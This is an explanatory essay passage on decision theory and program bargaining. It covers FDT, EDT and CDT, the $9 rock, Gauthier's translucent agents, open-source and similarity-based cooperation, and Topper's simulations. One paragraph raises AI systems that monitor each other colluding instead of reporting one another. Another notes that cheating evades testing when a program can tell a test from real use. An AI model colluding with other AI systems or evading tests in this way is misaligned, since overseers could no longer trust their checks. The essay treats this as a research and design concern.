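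If the CDT or EDT agent makes the offer instead, an updateless LDT responder still gets $9. Yudkowsky imagines a responder that looks for a policy that provably earns it $10, finds none, then looks for one that earns $9 and finds "reject any offer below $9". The proposer foresees this policy and offers $9, since keeping $1 is better than nothing.

EDT and FDT agents both name $5 against an exact copy whose number they have not yet learned, just as they cooperate with a twin. CDT does not determine what two copies will name, because each chooses the best response to whatever it expects the other to name.

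### When it pays to be read

Soares and Fallenstein use the number game to show an updateless agent getting the worse share. Its opponent is a human whom it can simulate perfectly. He doesn't know in detail how the agent works, but he has heard that it is a powerful predictor. He writes 9 because he expects the agent to foresee this and write 1, which it does. This is a version of the problem called "Agent Simulates Predictor".

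Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. The agent does worse here because the human knows that it can read him and will yield. Suppose instead that the agent could not read him and believed he would write $9 with probability p and $5 with probability 1 − p. Naming $5 would then have an expected value of $5(1 − p), which is more than the $1 from yielding if p is below 80%. A human who expected the agent to name $5 would do best to name $5 too.

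The human can gain by demanding more even if the agent often mispredicts him. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to numbers from 0 to 3, so the human chooses between a safe demand of 1 and a risky demand of 2. If the agent predicts him correctly with probability p, and a mistake leaves both with nothing, the risky demand has an expected value of 2p and is better whenever p exceeds one half. In the $10 game, demanding $9 is better than a safe $5 when 9p > 5, so the agent has to be right only about 56% of the time.

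Commenters on the post point out that the game is closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. One commenter adds that God would lose at Chicken, since a human could commit to driving straight, and God would foresee this and have to swerve. The commenters disagree about whether the human in the number game has made such a commitment. He has not bound himself to anything, but the result is the same as if he had shown the agent his number and left the room.

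FDT's advice depends on why the human believes that the agent yields. If he has studied the agent properly, his belief depends on how it behaves. If it always named $5 against people who tried this, he would know that it doesn't yield and would not write 9, so the agent has a reason to hold out. But if he relies on a rumour that he would have believed however the agent behaved, holding out earns the agent nothing.

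### The $9 rock

A rock with "$9" painted on it can do as well as the human. The rock is an *unresponsive agent*, meaning its act is fixed whatever the other side would do. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* argues that an LDT agent facing the rock would name $1, since no other number earns it anything, leaving the rock with $9. If an LDT agent took the rock's place, it would be playing another LDT agent, and by symmetry it could expect at most $5.

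The post then extends the argument to any agent, X. There are two cases:

1. *X always names $1 against the $9 rock.* Let the opponent be X. The rock gets $9 against it. If X plays against X, the two share at most $10 and neither can expect more than the other, so X averages at most $5. The rock does better than X against this opponent.
2. *X sometimes names another number against the $9 rock.* Let the opponent be the $9 rock. X averages less than $1 against it, because a higher number earns nothing and zero earns zero. A rock with "$1" painted on it always gets $1, so it does better than X.

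So for every agent, there is an opponent against which some other agent does better. The table gives the payoff to the player in each row. A "yielder" reads a rock's number and names whatever is left of the $10.

| | Against $1 rock | Against $5 rock | Against $9 rock | Against a yielder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 rock | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| $5 rock | $5 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $9 rock | $9 | $0 | $0 | $9 |
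| Yielder | $9 | $5 | $1 | at most $5 on average |

Against each of the three rocks, no player does better than the yielder. The $9 rock earns more than the yielder only when the opponent is a yielder. The proof therefore rules out an agent that does best against every opponent, but it doesn't show that being a $9 rock is generally a good idea. Two $9 rocks earn nothing from each other.

One commenter objects that a rational agent need only do as well as any other agent would have done in its place, not as well as its opponent. The proof meets this standard, because it replaces X with the rock and keeps the opponent the same. Another commenter finds the result unsurprising, since for any computable decision procedure, someone could construct an environment that predicts its choices and punishes them. The author agrees that it is a theorem of this kind, but uses it against the hope that an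 LDT agent never regrets its decision theory because it can always imitate whichever agent the environment favours. Here the environment contains another LDT agent, which can tell an imitator from a rock and refuse to yield to the imitator. Some commenters reply that a game against such an opponent is not a fair problem for judging decision theories.

### Natural and manufactured rocks

Some commenters argue that the rock is not an opponent, because it has no preferences and gains nothing from $9. If it is just part of the environment, an agent that takes the remaining $1 has not lost to anyone. Yudkowsky similarly says that a farmer should not reject the "offer" of a field that yields an unfairly small amount of grain.

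If somebody painted the rock and will collect the winnings, that person is the opponent. A company might do something similar by sending a representative who has no authority to negotiate. The proof still works if the rock has no preferences, since it only compares how much money different players make. But the objection does change how an FDT agent should respond, because someone may have painted the rock only because she expected the agent to yield.

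An FDT agent can therefore treat the two kinds of rock differently. A natural rock would show $9 whatever the agent's policy was, so refusing costs the agent $1 and gains nothing. But a person who makes a rock after working out that the agent yields would not have made it if the agent refused. If she would have proposed an even split instead, refusing earns the agent $4 more than yielding. A CDT agent faced with a rock takes the $1 in both cases, so people have a reason to keep making rocks for it.

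This is also why an agent can't get $9 from an LDT opponent by turning itself into a $9 rock. According to *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, an LDT opponent will refuse to yield to anyone who saw that rocks do well and so became one, or built a robot that always demands $9. Only a "truly natural" rock gets the $9. The trick does work against a CDT opponent.

This answer assumes that the reader can tell the two kinds of rock apart, but reading the code may not be enough. A program that only returns 9 looks the same whether a careless programmer wrote it years ago or a shrewd one wrote it after studying the agent. The two differ in their history, which the shrewd programmer has good reason to hide. An agent that can't learn the history must respond to both in the same way, and the best response depends on how often it would meet each kind.

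Becoming a rock is not a sure defence against threats either. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) argues that a threatener may be willing to punish the occasional rock to convince other victims that surrender is their best option.

### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

Yudkowsky suggests that the responder accept any offer it considers fair, and accept lower offers with a probability that leaves the proposer expecting slightly less than it would get from a fair offer. If the responder accepted every offer, proposers who could read it would offer $1. If it rejected every offer below what it considered fair, two agents who disagreed only slightly, with one thinking $5 fair and the other $4.99, could end up with nothing.

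Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the other side demands d, where d is more than 5. The responder accepts with probability

p = (5/d)^1.01

If the exponent were exactly 1, the demander would average d × 5/d = $5 whatever her demand d. With an exponent of 1.01, her average falls slightly as her demand rises. In the number game, accepting the demand means naming 10 − d, and rejecting it means naming a higher number.

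| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

A responder that always gave in to a $9 demand would get $1. Under this rule, it accepts with a probability just under 5/9 and averages about $0.55. But a demander who knows the rule would get slightly more on average by asking for $5 than by asking for $9. The rule can deter her only if she knows it and cannot predict the random draw. If she could read the draw as well as the code, she would demand $9 exactly when the responder was about to accept.

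The no-best-agent proof still applies to this rule. If the responder applies the rule to natural rocks, it averages $0.55 against a $9 rock when a $1 rock would get $1, so the second case applies. Yudkowsky would apply the rule only to rigid opponents that the agent believes somebody designed. The agent then always yields to natural rocks, and the first case applies, since a natural $9 rock gets $9 from it and a copy of the agent can expect at most $5. Under Yudkowsky's version, however, nobody can profit by making a rock that the agent can recognise as manufactured.

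People in experiments also reject low offers, which is irrational under CDT's analysis. In one set of results that Yudkowsky quotes, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers, 27% of $2 offers and 20% of $1 offers. Proposers therefore averaged $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and $1.80 by offering $1, a much harsher penalty for low offers than Yudkowsky's rule imposes. But participants who scored highly on a test of reflective thinking accepted 92% of $4 offers, so a proposer who knew they were facing such participants could average $5.52 by offering $4, compared with $4.95 from an even split.

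Responders are also much more likely to accept $2 when they know that the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more. This fits the logic of Yudkowsky's rule, because a policy of refusing could not have produced a better offer. It is weak evidence that people reason this way, since they cannot read each other's code. Yudkowsky suggests that they may have evolved an instinct or know what kinds of people they tend to meet. The usual explanation for refusing low offers is that it builds a useful reputation for being irrational. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* suggests that a habit of refusing $4 offers 17% of the time could be seen as building a reputation for following a rational policy.

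A very small penalty may not be enough if some responders accept low offers more often than others. Yudkowsky considers a population that accepts $3 offers 70% of the time, so that a proposer who keeps $7 averages $4.90. If more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts such offers 90% of the time, the proposer's overall average rises above $5, which makes offering $3 worthwhile. The other responders would then need to refuse more often to deter such offers.

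### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Suppose Alice thinks $5 each is fair, while Bob honestly thinks he deserves $6 and Alice $4. If both reject anything less than what they consider their fair share, neither gets anything. If Bob demands $6 and Alice follows Yudkowsky's rule, he averages $4.99 and she averages $3.33. If Alice demands $5 and Bob follows the same rule with his own idea of fairness, he accepts slightly less than four times in five, and each averages $3.99. Both lose by disagreeing, but neither can gain by pretending to think a larger share is fair.

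*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed an earlier version without random acceptance. An agent should take less than its fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than the agent considers fair for it. The paper's example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which two agents who can read each other get 12 each by always cooperating and 8 each by always defecting. The other side insists that a fair result would give it 13 and the agent 11. If the agent accepted this, others would have a reason to adopt the same idea of fairness. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side would have done better by agreeing to 12 each. The other side can also accept this result, because the agent gets less than the 11 that the other side considers fair.

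In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposes giving each player what the *other* considers that player's fair share. Alice would get $4, Bob would get $5, and $1 would go unclaimed. This is better for both than either result under the random rule. It also leaves them no reason to exaggerate their own claims, since neither player's idea of fairness affects what that player gets.

For the same reason, however, neither player loses anything by being mean to the other. Alice could decide that Bob deserves only $1 and still get her $4. One commenter imagines "pirates", agents that choose whatever is worst for the other side when two outcomes are equally good for themselves. Armstrong's rule gives pirates no incentive to behave, and Alice could even demand more from Bob by threatening to change her mind. Yudkowsky's rule penalizes a player for each step they insist on taking away from the fair split,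 but it wastes more money. Commenters also work out that Yudkowsky's 2013 scheme approaches Armstrong's as these penalties shrink towards zero.

Some waste may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky says Armstrong had proved that no bargaining method can both avoid waste and remove the parties' incentive to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky designed his own proposal to waste as little as possible while removing the incentive to claim too much.

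None of these proposals derives the fair split from a decision theory. In the $10 game, an even split is an obvious choice, and the Shapley value, a standard formula that pays players according to their average contribution, gives the same answer. But if the payoffs measure how much each agent values an outcome, equal numbers mean little, because doubling one agent's scale changes which split looks equal without changing its choices. The 2013 post assumes that some method supplies the fair point. *Cooperative Oracles* develops the idea mathematically by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. Even two updateless agents that read each other perfectly would therefore need something besides their decision theory to determine what to ask for, and in 2016 Yudkowsky knew of no formal solution for such a pair.

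## How complete must the reading be?

In most of the calculations so far, the reader had the agent's code or an accurate forecast of its behaviour. People and companies usually know less about each other. In the desert case, paying the driver was the better policy once she was right slightly more than half the time, but the traveller ran no risk that she would cheat him. When two parties must each judge the other on partial evidence, an agent willing to cooperate may meet one that defects, so being willing to cooperate is the better policy only if the readings are more accurate than the driver's had to be.

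### Gauthier's translucent agents

The philosopher David Gauthier worked out in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) how much better than guessing the reading must be. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for itself at the time, so it defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier thinks people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty.

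Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it mistakes him for one of its own kind with probability q, and he exploits it. In all other meetings both sides defect. Gauthier sets the payoffs at 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which are the 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the charitable funds divided by three. In the larger units:

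Value of constraint = r(1 + p) + (1 − r)(1 − q) = 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

Value of straightforward maximising = r(1 + 2q) + (1 − r) = 1 + 2rq

Constraint is better when rp > (1 − r)q + 2rq. Dividing by rq gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as a straightforward maximiser fools them. If only one person in ten is constrained, the ratio must exceed 11. Even when almost everyone is constrained, it must exceed 2.

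The required ratio also depends on the payoffs. Write T for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being the one exploited. The same steps then give

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + ((1 − r)/r) × (P − S)/(R − P)

In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma, cooperation is worth a million dollars and defecting adds only a thousand, so the required ratio in a half-constrained population is 1.002, which almost any ability to tell the two types apart would meet.

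Constrained maximisers can miss many chances to cooperate and still do better than straightforward maximisers. Suppose they recognise each other only 30% of the time and are exploited by a straightforward maximiser 5% of the time. The ratio is 6, which is high enough for constraint to do better in an evenly divided population. Such weak recognition is enough because a constrained maximiser cooperates only when it thinks it has found a partner. If it fails to recognise one, it forgoes the gains from cooperation but isn't exploited.

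Solving the condition for r, the share of constrained maximisers in the population, gives r > q/(p − q). With p at 80% and q at 20%, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers only when they make up more than a third of the population. Whichever type does worse has a reason to change, so two populations with the same skill at reading can end up with opposite habits if they start on different sides of that threshold.

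None of this depends on a particular decision theory. Gauthier compares dispositions that people hold before they meet, so even a CDT agent would use the same formula if it could choose its disposition before then.

According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010), the most doubted part of Gauthier's programme is his claim that agents who reason only about means and ends would adopt a disposition that limits their own future choices. Gauthier does not specify how they could do this.

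One weakness of the formula is that it treats p and q as fixed. A straightforward maximiser earns more as q rises, so it has a reason to learn to pass for a cooperator. In an evenly divided population with p at 80% and q at 20%, constrained maximisers average 1.3 and straightforward ones 1.2. If the straightforward maximisers learn to pass twice as often, raising q to 40%, they average 1.4 and the constrained maximisers 1.2.

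Gauthier's comparison also leaves out other dispositions. One is to cooperate with constrained maximisers but defect against unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does. An agent with this disposition would get 3 from each unconditional cooperator, where a constrained maximiser gets 2. If unconditional cooperators are common and easy to recognise, constrained maximisation is not the best disposition.

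### When an imitation looks the same

A submitted program supplies the mechanism that Gauthier's critics ask for, because its author cannot change it once it is running. Imitators remain a problem if programs see each other only in part. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Instead of the opponent's code, they give each program a belief that lists the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each.

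A rule called a transparency map determines which belief a program receives when it faces a given opponent. If the belief always identifies the opponent with certainty, the result is an ordinary program game. If every opponent produces the same belief, choosing a program is in effect choosing whether to cooperate or defect.

Between these extremes, the outcome depends on whether a player can change what her program does without changing what the other side sees. Suppose two programs cooperate, and one player can swap hers for a program that looks identical to the opponent's program but defects when given the belief it will receive. The opponent's program still has the same belief, so it cooperates, and she gets the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such a swap, the equilibria in which neither randomises over programs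 are exactly those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means only mutual defection.

This is true however detailed the reading is otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a tester who sees only how a program behaves on certain inputs. The program's owner can change its behaviour on every other input without the tester noticing. Testing deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish the real interaction from a test.

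### Eight programs that see each other in part

To measure how cooperation changes with the amount of information, Duclaux and colleagues built a library of eight programs. With full access to the opponent's code, the programs act as follows:

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Copies what the opponent would do against CooperateBot |
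| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
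| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it finds a short enough proof that the opponent defects against it |

The payoffs are 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. When the programs read each other's code in full, there are three kinds of equilibrium. In the first the players always cooperate, and in the second they always defect. The third kind has only one equilibrium, in which each player randomises among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, and both cooperate 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot at least one time in nine.

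Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those that score above average become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which score as well as it does once the defectors are gone.

With partial information, each program considers every opponent it might be facing and works out whether it would cooperate if it knew it faced that one. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, α, which measures its caution. A program with α at 0.8 cooperates only if it is at least 80% confident that it faces one of those opponents.

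The information comes either from behavioural signals, which make it hard to tell apart programs that act alike against most opponents, or from syntactic signals, which make it hard to tell apart programs with similarly structured code. Duclaux and colleagues measure the transparency of both as the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.5 provides as much information as one and a half questions.

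Cooperation did not rise gradually. At a caution of 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation appeared:

| Caution (α) | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
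| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these levels, cooperation in the simulated populations was 100%. Below them it was zero, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where populations cycled endlessly and both sides cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so the figures show only which behaviour this kind of competition selects.

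Caution limits cooperation in a way that Gauthier's formula does not show. Programs that require certainty cooperate only when they can identify the opponent exactly. Less cautious programs cooperate on much weaker evidence but lose some protection. The belief-based version of DupocBot can end up cooperating with a defector, because its actual opponent may not be one of the programs that led it to cooperate.

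The exact thresholds may not hold in other settings, since they depend on the eight programs and on how the signals blur them. Some outcomes, and therefore the thresholds, also depend on whether a program can prove, within its own limit on proof length, that another program's equally long search found nothing. This is an unsolved problem in logic, and the table assumes that the program can't. If it can, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but for the more cautious programs it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between.

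Duclaux and colleagues worry about cooperation. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system to check or argue against another. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither reported, then cooperation means collusion, and a designer would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### Complete code and an incomplete search

A program that has its opponent's full code may still read it incompletely if its search for proofs is limited. Duclaux and colleagues have proved Critch and colleagues' conjecture that DupocBot exploits CupodBot. Their proof covers programs with the same search limit, in a proof system that they specify exactly and that treats cooperation and defection alike.

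The argument uses a symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof about the programs into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices when they play each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues also construct a PrudentBot that runs in limited time, which was another open problem. It defects against CooperateBot, as intended. But whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the same unsolved question about proving that a search has failed. If such proofs are too long, two of these PrudentBots defect against each other.

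### Seeing only a similarity score

Programs can cooperate without any description of each other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues let each program see only a single number measuring how different the two are. The number might come from a mediator, or the programs might be able to see that they share a code base.

In the simplest case, each player chooses a threshold θ, and her program cooperates if the difference it measures is at most θ. That difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each program and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the thresholds are ½ and ¾, each program measures ¼ plus its noise, so the first cooperates a quarter of the time and the second half the time.

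If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. A player who wants her program to defect more must lower its threshold by a small amount x. Her program then cooperates with probability 1 − 2x, because the change lowers the threshold by x and also raises the measured difference by x. The larger difference also reduces the other program's probability of cooperating to 1 − x. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, she gains 1 × 2x from defecting more and loses 2 × x from the other program cooperating less. The two cancel, so she has no reason to change her threshold. If the other's cooperation is worth 3 to her instead of 2, she loses x overall by lowering it.

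The amount of noise makes no difference to this result. If it ranged from 0 to 100, both players could choose a threshold of 100 and the same argument would apply. The shape of the noise matters more. If the noise follows a bell curve and the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the players are in equilibrium only if they choose the same threshold and it is no higher than the peak of the curve. Half the noise lies above the peak, so each program cooperates at most half the time. Each player averages at most 1.5, midway between the payoffs for mutual defection (1) and mutual cooperation (2).

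*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that some measure of difference can support every outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could secure against a hostile opponent, which is the same set that players can reach when they see each other's full code. The measure may even be a single yes or no, such as an unforgeable seal showing whether the other player has submitted the agreed program. A long description that a cheat can match is therefore less useful than this one-bit signal.

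A natural similarity score also helps bargainers agree on what is fair, which was still a problem for agents that read each other perfectly. Suppose the game is the same for both players and each act adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, as in the charitable funds' dilemma. Under a few conditions on the score, the best equilibria then give both players the same payoff, because programs that treat each other differently can't be very similar. If the players are unequal, similarity doesn't help them agree on what is fair in this way.

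Learning systems do not find these equilibria on their own. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which each network received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The networks took turns adjusting to each other. All 26 runs from a random start ended at or near mutual defection. A network gains nothing by cooperating with similar opponents until its opponent does the same.

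Another 28 pairs were first trained to do well against exact copies of themselves and against random networks. This taught them to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large, and by the end of this stage they cooperated almost fully. When they were then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs settled into only partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

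### How sensitive selfish learners must be to each other

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, calculate when learners will start moving towards cooperation without such practice. Each player i controls a number θᵢ, and it cooperates with probability

pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ)

Here θⱼ is the other player's number, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and maps 0 to 50%. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. When γ is 0, neither responds.

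Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose both players begin by cooperating half the time. If one of them raises its chance of cooperating by a small amount δ, it loses 2δ when the other cooperates and 1δ when the other defects, or 1.5δ on average. But its higher number also raises the other's chance of cooperating by γδ. That is worth 3 to it when it is cooperating itself and 4 when it is defecting, or 3.5γδ on average. It therefore gains by cooperating more when 3.5γ > 1.5, that is, when

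γ > 3/7

In the general notation, the threshold is (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S), which equals ½ when T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

When Todorov and colleagues ran the learners at 100 values of γ, with 20 random starts near the midpoint for each, average cooperation crossed 50% close to the predicted value in all four games. But the threshold describes only the initial direction of learning. At a coupling of 0.7, well above 3/7, it is not an equilibrium for both players to set their numbers to the maximum of 5 and almost always cooperate. A player that drops its number to about −4.5 cooperates only 27% of the time, while the other still cooperates 86% of the time because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the top. The defector's payoff rises from 3 to almost 4. At a coupling of 1.5, a drop of this size no longer increases the defector's payoff.

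The players also do not choose how sensitive they are to each other. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn this coupling as well, networks that began with strong coupling cooperated, but those that began with none did not reliably develop it. As with the networks that had similarity scores, selfish learners can cooperate under some arrangement, but they reach it dependably only if somebody starts them close to it.

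### What each theory does with a partial reading

These results apply to programs and dispositions regardless of where they came from. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* takes the viewpoint of the people who submit the programs, for whom the game is an ordinary strategic one, to avoid the philosophical dispute over what the agent itself should do. A CDT player can submit a cautious DupocBot or a threshold of 1 for entirely causal reasons. Todorov's learners don't need a decision theory either, since each one's number causes the other's response.

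The theories diverge when the other party has partly read the agent itself and both must act. A CDT agent defects however well the other party can read it. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, EDT and FDT agents cooperate only if the other party's probability of cooperating is more than ½ higher when they cooperate than when they defect. The coupling threshold for those payoffs is also ½, because both conditions weigh a sure loss of 1 against a possible gain of 2.

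An EDT agent can do better with a similarity score than with its near-copy's full code. If it learns from the code what the near-copy will do, it defects, whereas the score is evidence only that the two are alike.

An FDT agent has to know what a similarity score measures. Two programs with nearly the same code probably compute nearly the same function, so similar code gives the agent some reason to cooperate. Similar behaviour against a few opponents gives it less, because the programs may have acted alike for unrelated reasons.

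EDT and FDT agents that can only partly read an opponent can lose to a defector even when they judge the odds correctly. Suppose an EDT or FDT agent learns that its opponent is an exact copy with probability 60% and a CDT agent otherwise. It cooperates, because the expected value of cooperating is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and that of defecting is 1. But 40% of the time the opponent is the CDT agent, which defects and gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

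## What happened when such agents were run against each other?

An agent that cooperates on partial evidence sometimes loses to a defector, and how much it loses overall depends on which opponents it keeps meeting. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated a population of CDT and FDT agents in which those with high payoffs multiply and those with low payoffs die off, so the mix of opponents changes as they play. Topper left out EDT, citing its "problems and unpopularity".

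### Topper's prisoner's dilemma

The population has 10,000 agents of three types, in equal numbers at the start. Cooperators always cooperate, CDT agents always defect, and FDT agents calculate what to do. An agent earns 10 for exploiting a cooperator, 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 1 for being exploited. Agents meet at random 100 times in each generation. The program then copies 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, and removes 1%, mostly low earners. It also gives 0.1% a new type at random.

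Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent combines this signal with the mix of types in the population to get π, the probability that the other agent also uses FDT. It assumes that another FDT agent with the same signal will make the same choice.

Suppose the signal indicates an FDT agent, and let p be its accuracy. With probability pπ, the other is an FDT agent that has also received an FDT signal, so cooperating earns 7 where defecting would earn 4. In every other case the other's act is independent of the agent's, and cooperating earns 3 less than defecting. The agent therefore cooperates when

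pπ > 1/2

In the first generation p and π are both 0.9, so FDT agents cooperate when they receive an FDT signal. They defect on the other two signals. The average payoffs to the type in each row are then:

| | Against CDT | Against Cooperator | Against FDT | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| FDT | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than CDT agents against the first two types because they sometimes mistake these opponents for other FDT agents. Their whole advantage comes from meeting each other, and it was enough for them to take over the population.

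Topper then weakened the signal. When it was accurate 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents, but at about 65% they eventually became dominant. The condition above explains the cut-off. Once the Cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, a 65% signal makes pπ about 0.51, and a 60% signal makes it 0.45. FDT agents also did well in six runs with random payoffs.

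FDT agents took over even when CDT agents began with a large majority, but only with mutation. Without it, the ratio stayed at about nine CDT agents to one FDT agent. Mutation assigns new types at random, so in a population of mostly CDT agents it creates more FDT agents than it removes, whatever either type earns. Topper reports that FDT agents began cooperating only when the two groups were about equal. This is puzzling, because with a 90% signal the condition for cooperating holds once FDT agents make up about 6.5% of the population. Cooperation would start near one half if the signal were about 65%.

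The way the simulation is coded largely determines the outcome. FDT agents assume that others with the same signal will choose as they do, and the code makes this true. Real agents would have to establish it for themselves. A simple program with no decision theory, which cooperates when it sees an FDT signal and otherwise defects, would earn the same as Topper's FDT agents in the first generation. Gauthier's constrained maximisers would do much the same.

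Topper also points out a flaw in the FDT agents. They defect whenever the signal wrongly indicates another type, even when the whole population consists of FDT agents and each knows this. When the signal is 90% accurate, both sides therefore cooperate only 81% of the time.

### A predictor and a guessing game

Topper's second simulation uses the transparent Newcomb problem. Each of 3,000 agents faces a predictor that is right 99% of the time, with $10,000 in the larger box and $1,000 in the smaller. FDT agents leave the $1,000 when both boxes are full and average $9,910. CDT agents take both and average $1,100.

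FDT agents spread so quickly that the population's make-up after 200 generations was the same even when it started with only CDT agents. When Topper chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly took over in three of the first six runs. If the predictor is too inaccurate for the given payoffs, FDT agents take both boxes, just as CDT agents do, so neither type has an advantage.

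The agents never meet in this game, so the simulation can only repeat the calculation. A causal decision theorist who already accepts that one-boxers earn more on average learns nothing from seeing their numbers grow.

The third simulation is a guessing game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two-thirds of the average. A third of the agents guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. Topper's FDT agents take everyone into account and assume that other FDT agents will make the same guess. The CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of their forecast. Solving for both guesses together gives 21.05 for FDT agents and 23.68 for CDT agents. Two-thirds of the resulting average is 21.05, so the FDT agents are exactly right.

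The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper's CDT agents ignored part of the crowd, which CDT does not require. A CDT agent can expect other CDT agents to guess as it does while believing that its own guess does not influence theirs. If Topper's CDT agents had reasoned this way, both types would have guessed 20 and tied. Topper concedes that the CDT agents' reasoning is "perhaps rather shallow".

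### The source-code tournaments

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Each entrant submitted one program, written in the programming language Scheme. Each program played every other entry once and had ten seconds to choose a move. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in the charitable funds' dilemma. A program that ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had met a defector.

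*Program equilibrium* theory might lead one to expect conditional cooperators to win. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time. Luck played a large part, however, since three programs that all simply cooperated scored 24, 28 and 26. A commenter reran the tournament 100 times and got a different order:

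| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Chose at random, usually defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random, with even odds | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, with even odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Never cooperated in the original tournament | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated only with the three programs that always cooperate | 33 | 37.08 |
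| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

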